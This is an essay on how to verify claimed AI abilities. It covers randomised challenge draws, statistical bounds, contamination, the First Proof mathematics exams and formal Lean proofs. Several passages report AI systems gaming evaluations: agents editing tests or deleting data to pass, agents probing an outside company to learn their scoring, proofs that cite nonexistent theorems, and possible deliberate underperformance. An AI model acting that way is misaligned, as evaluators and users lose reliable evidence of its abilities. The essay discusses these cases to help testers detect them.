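A problem can be listed as open decades after someone solved it. This was true of the ten "previously unsolved" problems that an OpenAI manager credited GPT-5 with solving in 2025. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that Erdős left his problems scattered over many disorganised sources, and that mathematicians have wasted effort on some that others had already solved. A solution may not mention the problem it solves. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems,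 moving closer to transforming math*, reports that Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that settled problem 1089 without the paper's author realising.

Problems that had already been solved can make up much of a system's apparent success. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and his colleagues used AI to work through 700 Erdős problems labelled as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that they classified 13 as addressed, of which eight already had solutions in the literature and five seemed to have new ones. It warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 combine problem solving with literature search and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were open.

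Lists of open problems also go out of date. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, moved four out of its open set after solutions appeared in 2026. A problem may also be open only because nobody has tried to solve it. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, says that most of its problems have probably had little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia entry for the sequence lists no links or references.

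Famous problems are less likely to have an overlooked solution in the literature. Specialists have worked for decades on most of those Bloom chose, and somebody would probably have noticed a solution. A verifier should still have specialists search the literature again after a success, since they may be able to tell from the system's proof where to look.

### Predictions and experiments

When nobody knows the answer and no program can check it, the verifier can sometimes test it against future events or experiments. The verifier can collect a flood-forecasting system's forecasts for the coming year, or ask a catalyst-design system for ten compounds that a laboratory can make and measure. Nobody can leak next year's river levels, and the results bear directly on something people want to know. However, a year may bring only a handful of floods, and a laboratory may spend months on ten compounds.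 A compound may also fail because a technician made a mistake.

A high score can mean little by itself. In a town that floods one month in fifty, a forecaster who always predicts "no flood" is right 98% of the time, so the system has to beat that rule. The catalysts need a comparison too, such as ten compounds that chemists chose for the same purpose.

The verifier must also receive all of the prover's predictions before the events. A swindler can send a different set of ten yes-or-no predictions to each of 1,024 people, covering every possible combination. One of them will see ten correct predictions and may pay for an eleventh. Some provers can also cause what they predict, for example by forecasting that a share price will rise and then buying the shares.

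### Showing superhuman ability through text alone

Suppose a stranger in a text chat claims to be a superhuman AI. The verifier sees only the replies, so the stranger could instead be a person with a search engine, a team of experts or an ordinary commercial model.

She could send dozens of complicated questions at once. Quick answers to all of them would rule out a single unaided person, but a large team could divide up the questions, and commercial models already answer long questions in seconds. Obscure trivia is a weaker test because a good searcher can find most of it. She could instead give the stranger a three-digit number and ask them to square it, subtract 17, and repeat with the result. Starting from 317, this gives 100,472 and then 10,094,622,767. Hardly anyone could do this instantly in their head, but a few lines of code would do it.

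The stranger might offer a design for a new machine. The verifier would have to build the machine to check the design, and even if it worked, a hidden group of engineers could have spent years designing it before the chat began.

She would do better to set a short deadline and a problem that the stranger could not have prepared, with an answer she can check with little effort. The deadline is most useful for a single problem that needs a long chain of reasoning. A thousand experts can answer a thousand separate questions as fast as one expert can answer one, but they can't do a week's worth of consecutive steps in a minute.

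Factoring works well in a chat. The verifier pastes in a fresh 600-digit product and multiplies the factors she gets back. A formal proof is also text, so she could pick one of the 51 conjectures on Epoch's list that were still unsolved at the end of October 2026 and ask for a proof within the hour. Even Astra's fastest solution in Epoch's attempts took five hours. One valid proof might mean that the stranger already had a solution, but that is hard to believe if she picks five conjectures at random and gets five proofs.

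She would then have strong evidence that whoever answered can do something that no publicly known person or program can, at least in that field. She still wouldn't know that it was an AI, because an intelligence agency with a secret factoring method, like the one in Yung's story, would send back the same factors.

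## Drawing challenges at random and deciding how many

A verifier must decide which checkable problems to use and how many. If she publishes her list in advance, the prover can prepare for just those problems. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a company that knows the test questions beforehand can get a model certified as over 99% accurate even though the model correctly answers fewer than 30% of new questions of the same kind.

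Letting the prover choose the problems is worse than drawing them at random, because the verifier can't tell how many failures the prover left out.

A random draw deals with both difficulties if it happens after the vendor has stopped changing the system. The vendor can't prepare for months that nobody has chosen yet, and the share of drawn months that the system passes estimates the share it would pass in the whole pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analyses ordinary AI benchmarks the same way, treating their questions as a random draw from a much larger population. This is correct when a verifier actually draws her challenges at random. For most benchmarks it is only an assumption, and it is false for a list like FrontierMath Erdős, which a mathematician chose by taste.

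### The steps of the draw

The hospital and the vendor may not trust each other to run the draw. If so, they can use a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so someone who publishes a fingerprint today and the file next week can't have changed the file in between.

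Cryptographers call such a published fingerprint a *commitment*. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) lists the two properties it needs: it reveals nothing about the contents, and nobody can later reveal different contents that match it. A plain hash lacks the first property if the contents are easy to guess. If the secret is the name of a month, anyone can hash all twelve names and compare. To prevent this, the person committing adds a long random string, called a *salt*, before hashing and reveals it together with the secret. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast events, each agent publishes a hash of its predictions combined with a salt. When the agent later reveals both, a program recomputes the hash.

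With these tools, the roster test could run as follows:

1. The hospital defines the pool, which is the 120 months from January 2016 to December 2025, and publishes the program that will alter the staff lists.
2. The vendor freezes the system and publishes hashes of the model and of the script that runs it.
3. The hospital publishes a salted hash of its checking program, so that it can't change the marking after seeing the rosters. A verifier with an answer key would commit to that too.
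4. Each side secretly picks a random number and publishes a salted hash of it. Once both hashes are public, both sides reveal their numbers, and the sum becomes the *seed* from which a public program picks the months and alters the staff lists.
5. The vendor runs the system on every chosen month, and the hospital counts a missing roster as a failure.
6. The hospital reveals its checking program and salt, and anyone can repeat the draw and the marking.

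Step 4 is fair because every month is equally likely as long as one side picks its number at random, whatever the other side does. Suppose the two sides need only one month, the hospital's number is 52 and the vendor's is 81. The sum is 133, which is more than the 120 months available, so they subtract 120 and get month 13, January 2017. The side that reveals second could still work out the result and refuse to continue, so the rules should count a refusal as a loss.

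The hash in step 2 fixes which model the vendor promised to use, but doesn't show that the vendor used it. To check this, the hospital would have to run the model itself or demand a cryptographic proof of the computation. The hashes also need a reliable date. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a commit-and-reveal scheme for benchmark scores on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter.

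A verifier may want to keep the answers secret permanently, for example because they concern dangerous chemistry. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a benchmark that publishes only a hash of each reference answer, so people can check the AI's answer by hashing it and comparing the two. Because anyone must be able to do this, the hash can't include a secret salt, and an outsider can still find a short answer by hashing guesses until one matches.

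### How many challenges

A system with a true success rate of *p* passes all *n* challenges with probability *p*ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *p* is 0.05^(1/*n*) and smaller at any lower rate, so if the system passes every challenge, 0.05^(1/*n*) is the 95% lower bound on its success rate. A verifier who always calculates the bound this way will set it too high at most one time in twenty.

| Challenges, all passed | 95% lower bound on the success rate | Chance that a system with a true rate of 99% passes them all |
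|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 82% |
| 59 | 95% | 55% |
| 100 | 97% | 37% |
| 299 | 99% | 5% |

The last column shows the drawback of requiring a perfect score. Fifty-nine straight passes would support the vendor's claim of a success rate of at least 95%, but a system that succeeds 99% of the time would fail that test almost half the time. If the hospital instead draws 200 challenges and accepts up to four failures, a system with a true success rate of 95% passes less than 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% passes about 95% of the time. In the hospital's trial, the system produced 197 valid rosters out of 200, so the lower bound on its success rate is about 96%.

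A small sample with some failures leaves a wide range of possible true success rates. Seven passes in ten are compatible with any true rate from about 35% to 93%. A system with a true rate of 35% would pass seven or more only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 93% would pass seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

Many AI evaluations use a shortcut based on the bell curve, adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) from the observed rate. For ten passes out of ten, the term under the root is zero, so the shortcut implies that the tester knows the success rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the shortcut on simulated evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval,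 which dates from 1927, or a simple Bayesian one. Both give roughly 39% to 89% for seven passes in ten. The wider range of 35% to 93% comes from the exact method. Bowyer and colleagues consider this method too cautious for everyday use, but it suits a verifier who would rather understate an ability than overstate it.

The verifier also has to consider how easily a prover without the ability could pass. If such a prover passes each challenge with chance *s*, it passes *k* independent ones with chance *s*ᵏ. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a guesser gets ten out of ten about once in a million tests. But if a free program already solves 90% of the months in the pool, it has a 35% chance of solving ten out of ten. The hospital would need 132 challenges to reduce that to one in a million, and finding harder months would take less effort.

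The formula fails if one cause can produce all the passes. If there is a 1% chance that someone leaked the challenges to the vendor, a bluffer has about a 1% chance of passing, no matter how many challenges there are.

### Attempts that nobody reports

A system that succeeds in only 20% of its attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which would give the vendor a success to show.

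Companies can make the same kind of selection among versions of a model. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where users compare models' answers, and released the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on one such platform, Chatbot Arena. In its simulations, testing ten variants and keeping the best raised the top score by about 100 points. Its real submissions showed that even submitting identical copies of a model can raise the top score, presumably because each copy meets different opponents and voters and one scores higher by chance.

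Copies of a model gain much less on a fixed list of questions, where they mostly get the same ones right. Yang and Chen calculate that picking the best of 27 related variants can inflate a score as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the related variants are. An outsider usually doesn't know how many variants there were or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen work out, for each level of similarity, the most hidden variants there could have been for a published lead to still hold up.

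Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, each pair from two different providers. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even without any selection among variants, so allowing for selection would not change the conclusion. A company may still try as many variants as it likes, as long as it chooses one before the draw and the verifier tests that one on fresh challenges.

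### When one success is enough

Sometimes the claim is only that a system can do something at all. A single valid proof of an open conjecture establishes such a claim, however many attempts failed before it. One success is enough if the verifier has checked the answer and luck would be very unlikely to produce it across all the attempts. A guesser with ten attempts at a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once, so one correct answer would be almost no evidence of ability. In contrast, even a million guesses almost certainly wouldn't find the factors of a 600-digit product.

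One success can also be enough to justify a warning. If a system breaks into a well-defended test network once in a hundred attempts, that may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The number of attempts still matters because it determines the resources needed for each success.

Evidence that a system is reliable has to include all its attempts, not just the successful ones. Researchers distinguish between *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts, and *pass^k*, the share that it solves every time. Suppose a system succeeds in 70% of its attempts on average. If every attempt at every task has an independent 70% chance of success, the system solves about 97% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only about 34% all three times. If it always solves the same 70% of tasks and never the others, both figures are 70%.

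Real systems fall between these extremes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, five times on each of 191 tasks ranging from web research to simulated customer service. Models that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages, includes GPT-6 Astra. On one group of tasks, Astra succeeded in all three attempts at every task it solved at all, while GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task in all three attempts. Consistency therefore has to be measured on the kind of task the claim is about.

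The hospital can rerun an unreliable system until a roster passes its check. A company that can't check its system's answers doesn't know which attempt to keep, so it needs a system that is right nearly every time.

### Challenges that resemble each other

The calculations above assume that the challenges are independent. The hospital's pool has only 120 months, so a test with 200 challenges has to use some months more than once with different staff lists. A December with many public holidays may be hard whoever is on the list. If the hospital used only 20 months, with ten staff lists each, and the results for any two lists from the same month had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 challenges would give only as much information as about 36 independent ones (200/(1 + 9 × 0.5)).

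Miller found effects of this size in real benchmarks. DROP asks several questions about each passage of text. The usual formula put the standard error (the typical size of the random error) of one model's score at 0.44 points. Allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34 points, about what a benchmark with a ninth as many independent questions would give. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, allowing for the repeated questions nearly doubled the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction is unreliable when there are few groups of related questions, and suggest a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ.

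Running the system several times on the same challenge reduces the role of luck in each result but doesn't add new challenges. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). The rest comes from which questions the tester happened to draw.

### Stopping when the result looks good

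Someone who can end the test at any time can wait for a lucky moment. A prover that passes half its challenges by chance has about a 75% probability of having more passes than failures at some point during the first ten, so a vendor who can stop the test then will usually be able to report a majority of passes.

The simplest protection is to fix the number of challenges in advance. But challenges can be expensive, and a verifier may want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that lets her check the evidence after every challenge. The method is based on an imaginary bet, and a simple version works for the rosters.

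Suppose the hospital wants to show that the system fails less than 5% of the time. A gambler starts with $1. Each valid roster multiplies his money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.05. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, he breaks even on average, because 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1. If the rate is higher, he loses on average. In either case, his chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. The hospital can therefore stop as soon as he reaches $20 and claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

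With no failures, this takes 62 rosters, compared with 59 in a test of fixed length. A single failure raises the number to 124. Li and colleagues reduce that increase by dividing the gambler's money among bets of different sizes, since a failure loses much less money on the smaller bets.

### Failures too rare to sample

Even a perfect record leaves room for rare failures. After *n* passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean runs can't rule out a failure that happens once in 200 runs. Ruling out one that happens once in a million runs would take about three million clean runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often answers orders of magnitude more queries than its developer used in testing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour testers had almost no chance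 of seeing will appear regularly in public use. At ten million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about ten times a day.

Both works propose ways to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs without waiting for it to appear in ordinary tests. But the tester has to define the behaviour first, and nobody at the hospital had thought of deleted leave requests.

Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, since a developer can often fix the failures already seen in testing. They tried their method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified 538 kinds of failure. At first, about 15% of sessions contained a new kind. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind had fallen below 10%.

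Their bound treats a misplaced comma and a deleted database alike. Li and colleagues note that no sampling method can limit expected harm if a failure too rare to detect can do unlimited damage. The hospital therefore has to limit the damage directly, as it does by keeping a protected copy of the leave requests.

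## Running the test so that nothing but the ability can pass it

A random draw stops a vendor from preparing for particular months, but a prover without the ability can still pass in other ways. A planner in the vendor's office could repair the rosters by hand, for example, or the system could change the program that checks them. Before the test, the verifier should list these possibilities, guard against each one and decide how she would know if a safeguard had failed.

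| Other way to pass | Precaution | Sign that the precaution failed |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contained the answers | Use problems written after training ended, or change the details of old ones | The system does much worse on fresh problems, or its answers repeat the wording of an old source |
| Someone leaked the problems | Draw them after the vendor freezes the system, and show them to as few people and outside services as possible | The system does much worse on a second set that nobody outside has seen |
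| People helped | Run the system without the vendor and keep complete logs | The logs have gaps, or the system succeeds only when the vendor runs it |
| A different model answered | Use an ordinary customer account, or run the model on the verifier's own machines | The version on sale does worse on similar problems |
| The system had extra attempts or computing | Fix the attempts, time and budget, and count every attempt | The bill or running time exceeds the limit, or repeat runs succeed less often |
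| The system interfered with the scoring | Keep the checking program and its data where the system can't reach them | A second, independently written check rejects answers that the first one accepted |

None of these signs is conclusive. A second set of problems may be harder, and an unreliable system may fail to repeat a genuine success. But each sign gives the verifier a reason to investigate before she accepts the result.

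### Old answers and accidental advantages

Training data is the hardest of these to control, because the developer chose it long before the test. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a test with fixed problems, a fixed budget and no human guidance deals with unreported failures, hidden costs and human help. It doesn't deal with *contamination*, the overlap between a test and what a model read in training. Contamination ranges from reproducing a published solution to combining known results and techniques, which mathematicians also do in legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a given solution lies in that range.

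If new problems appear regularly, testers can use recent ones, which the model is less likely to have seen in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software faults into working attacks, but those faults might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test using faults from June to August 2026. A recent date doesn't help if the developer had early access to the material, which is the issue in a dispute over OpenAI and unpublished drafts.

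A prover can also gain an advantage by accident. Epoch metered Astra at the wrong prices on the Erdős problems, so the attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't need to repeat them, because attempts that failed with the extra money would also have failed without it.

### First Proof's first batch

The organisers of the First Proof exam changed its procedure completely between the first batch of problems and the second, which shows how much it matters how a test is run. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that they had already proved the answers, in roughly five pages or less each, and had kept the proofs off the internet and out of talks. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released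 them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. Most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger works whose main results the mathematicians thought too hard for current systems.

To choose the questions, the authors tried about 20 candidates on commercial models from Google and OpenAI. They switched off the setting that lets the companies train on conversations, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. The companies therefore had many of the questions, though not the authors' answers, on their servers before the public saw them. This doesn't mean anyone there looked at them.

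Anyone could take part, and the organisers neither supervised the attempts nor marked them. OpenAI entered a model that it was still training. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reported that the company first thought at least five of its ten answers were probably correct, then raised this to six, and that mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI wrote that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts. It had also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT to verify and format the answers. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company's admission that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful in earlier attempts.

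Even if all six proofs were correct, they were evidence of what the model could do when its developers chose among its attempts and sometimes steered it. The organisers' own trials allowed only one attempt per question and no follow-up. According to The Sociable, the public models GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up. OpenAI's higher number could have come from a better model, the extra attempts or the suggestions, and nobody outside the company could work out how much each had contributed. The model wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment either.

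The organisers also found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to check, according to the FAS Current, a Harvard publication.

### The second batch

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that addresses most of the rows in the table above. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September, and each wrote a statement in advance about how novel and difficult their problem was.

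The organisers ran each system on a fresh rented computer, gave it all ten problems and let it work for up to 24 hours without further input. Each system had one attempt, but a harness could call its models any number of times during it. Three of the four systems were university harnesses: ProofCouncil from a team at ETH Zürich and Aarhus, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA and Momus from Princeton. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a short prompt that OpenAI had written. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was also the main model in ProofCouncil and the Moonshot Harness, while Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

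About 30 specialists marked the 39 solutions, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. The editors then rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected, and the first two ratings counted as a pass. A gap in a proof counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

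| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | None | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
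| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passed** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cost** | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at about 27 times the cost. It delivered no answer to problem 6 after repeated errors on OpenAI's servers, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to that problem came from a separate retry. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would also have produced a flawless solution, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave ProofCouncil's result as "six or seven". Six is right if missing answers count as failures, but rules for technical faults should treat every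 system alike. Momus passed one problem, which may understate its ability, because timeouts or similar errors corrupted at least four calls to its model.

The referees repeatedly found that the solutions explained routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. On problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote clearly about the easy material, then covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph about standard arguments, with citations that didn't support it. On problem 4, it quoted a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. On problem 5, it made a subtler error by treating a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, and so avoided the main difficulty. The referees thought a non-specialist would struggle to find the mistake. A marker who judged these solutions by their length or general competence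 could easily have passed them.

Problem 2 shows how a test can be contaminated even when the solution is unpublished. Richard Schwartz had recently proved how short a paper Möbius band can be relative to its width. He gave the systems a variant that they couldn't solve simply by citing his theorem. He wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. The three systems that passed had all translated his published proof, and two even reproduced his labels without crediting him for the argument. A journal would have treated this as plagiarism. Finding the right proof and adapting it is still useful, but these passes are poor evidence that the systems could have discovered the central idea.

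ProofCouncil solved problem 5 by a different route from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The authors had needed four to five weeks and a combination of specialists.

Problem 3 shows why a question should specify what counts as an answer. The task was to find which probabilities satisfy a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses, but its contributors had only a partial answer, mainly that the inequality holds for all probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed this result but proved others, including a new family of cases, and the referees passed it. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried to cover much more, but their proofs relied on lemmas that weren't in the works they cited. In passing ProofCouncil, the referees were therefore partly deciding how much of an answer was enough.

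### What the second design left open

Nature described the second batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal marking by mathematicians. The organisers also ran the systems themselves, which ruled out human selection among attempts and made hidden human guidance very unlikely. They published the solutions, referee reports, logs and source code, so outsiders can check much of this.

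The organisers still had to trust the AI companies in some respects. Contributors tried out their problems on commercial models under *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the provider promises not to keep the conversations. This was safer than in the first batch, when conversations were stored for 30 days, but the organisers couldn't verify the promise. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on these terms, so they left it out of the trials.

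The trials may also have biased the comparison against Momus. It relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models used in the trials, and none of those models solved any of the ten problems. The trials included weaker versions of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but not that model itself. The effect may be small, since the organisers discarded only two candidate problems at this stage. Still, they were looking for problems that standard approaches couldn't solve, so the results don't estimate how often a system would prove an ordinary lemma from a mathematician's work. Ten problems would also be too few for a precise estimate.

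The systems could also use the internet to call their models and fetch papers. This makes the test more like real research, where mathematicians can look things up, but it also means a system could find a solution online. The models ran on the companies' servers, where the organisers couldn't inspect them. Because the organisers accepted only public models, anyone can later compare the results with the version on sale. The same rule excluded unreleased models like the one OpenAI had used in February, so the scores neither confirm nor refute claims about those.

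Finally, the first batch had no funding, but the foundation that ran the second asked for donations from companies whose systems it considered testing. Anthropic and OpenAI gave money without conditions. The money went toward costs such as modest research grants for the referees, but not to the editors or the foundation's directors. Nothing in the published decisions suggests favouritism, and the referees didn't know which system they were marking. But if the foundation needs such donations for the next round, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

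### The third batch

In October 2026 the organisers tested five systems on ten more problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reported that together the systems solved all ten. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the individual totals. ProofCouncil, which now used GPT-6 Astra as its main model, solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four, and Anthropic's Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Humanize solved none. It runs on Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download.

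This time, referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score below a missing one, which got zero. A solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Siege submitted only five answers, and three were correct. Under the old scoring, it would have lost nothing by submitting five more doubtful proofs, which the referees would have had to read. For a user who can't check proofs, a system that withholds doubtful ones may be more useful than its total of three suggests.

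Harnesses had very different effects. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone, but it cost $1,888 compared with Astra's $36. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Astra among MerLean's models too, yet MerLean solved three fewer problems than Astra alone. A harness's low score can therefore understate what the model inside it can do.

According to First Proof, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if its earlier total includes problem 6, for which it had submitted nothing. Its total rose from six to nine according to the decisions published in June. The problems were also different and allowed longer proofs, so the increase doesn't measure progress exactly. First Proof found that the leading companies' models cited the literature substantially better than before, although only four of Astra's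 ten solutions had adequate citations.

Once the organisers publish the answers, the problems lose much of their value as a test. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes running a system called Ansatz on the third batch using the published report. The team kept the system offline and removed the passages that revealed the intended answers. But another language model marked the results by comparing them with the published answers rather than reviewing the proofs, so it could miss the kind of gaps that the referees had found in June. First Proof plans to use new problems for its fourth batch in January 2027.

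### Attempts in which the system cheats

First Proof's systems wrote documents for people to read, so they had little opportunity to interfere with the marking. A system that carries out tasks on a computer has more. A coding agent can edit the tests that its program must pass, and a roster system can delete the leave requests that make a month difficult to schedule. In July 2026, AI agents under test acted against an outside company, apparently to learn how they were being scored.

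If the tester discovers cheating afterwards, she has to decide how to count it. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol three very different time horizons, each based on a different way of counting cheating.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a system cheats on 20% of its attempts, however long the task, and the scorer accepts all of them. It also completes 50% of two-hour tasks honestly, 40% of four-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the system's success rate is 50% at two hours, so its time horizon is two hours. If she counts cheating as success, each rate rises by 20 points, and the time horizon is eight hours. If she excludes the attempts that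 involved cheating, 80 of every 100 four-hour attempts remain and 40 of those succeed, so the time horizon is four hours.

The two-hour figure is the length of task the system completes honestly half the time when cheating is possible. It may understate the system's ability, because the system might have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. The eight-hour figure measures how often the system gets past this scorer, so it reflects both the system's ability and the scorer's weaknesses. The four-hour figure leaves out the attempts where the system cheated. It would be a fair estimate if the system cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving out those attempts removes many of its failures and overstates its ability.

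To find out what the system would have done without the opportunity to cheat, the tester has to fix the tasks so that cheating no longer works, and then run them again. The tester can't learn this by counting the original results differently.

### Two honest scores for one model

Even without cheating, a model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the software it runs with. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's plain harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features for preserving its reasoning. The lower score is the one to compare with other models' results on the plain harness. OpenAI quoted the higher score when it launched Astra, and that score matters to customers who will use the model with those features.

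Running every model with the same harness doesn't necessarily give them an equal chance, because a model that relies on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. But if only one company can use an adapted harness, its lead may come from the adaptation. A hospital comparing two roster systems could run both with the same simple script, then let each vendor supply its own script under the same limits on time and cost. The hospital should report both sets of results. A large difference between them would suggest that the simple script holds one of the systems back, although a system that deliberately underperformed could do badly with either script.

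## Checking a formal proof against the claim that was announced

The specialists who marked First Proof's second batch had to read every step of 39 solutions, because a gap could be anywhere. If the prover supplies a formal proof in Lean, a program checks the steps, and the verifier has to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. She can then accept a proof from a system she doesn't trust, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. The program doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the company announced. Experts have disagreed about that for two of OpenAI's largest claims.

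### How Lean checks a proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, discuss a small theorem that can also illustrate how Lean works. It says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In Lean, it looks roughly like this:

```
theorem claim (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := sorry
```

The first brackets introduce a real number x, and the second introduce the assumption, named h, that x is at least −1. The conclusion follows the colon. The word *sorry* is a placeholder for the missing proof.

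A prover replaces the *sorry* with an object built from smaller proofs. Lean treats the theorem "every square is at least 0" as a function that takes a number, here x − 1, and returns a proof that its square is at least 0. The assumption h leads to a proof that x + 1 is at least 0. Another theorem takes these two proofs and returns a proof that the product (x − 1)²(x + 1) is at least 0. Multiplying this out gives x³ − x² − x + 1, which completes the proof.

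A small program called the *kernel* checks that every function in this construction receives what it requires. If the prover supplies a proof about x + 2 where the construction needs one about x + 1, the kernel rejects it. This check requires no insight into polynomials. The kernel examines only the finished proof, so an AI system can guess, search or produce a thousand wrong versions first.

### What a person still has to read

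The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but the statement may not mean what it appears to mean. Suppose a theorem assumes both that x is less than 3 and that x is greater than 5. No number satisfies both assumptions, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Lean's conventions can also give a familiar formula an unexpected meaning in the cases that matter. In its standard library, 1 divided by 0 is 0, and so is 3 − 5 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative.

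Definitions are a larger source of trouble, because a mistake in one can make a hard theorem easy to prove. The polynomial theorem uses only ordinary arithmetic, but a theorem about fluids needs definitions of a smooth flow, its energy and the forces acting on it.

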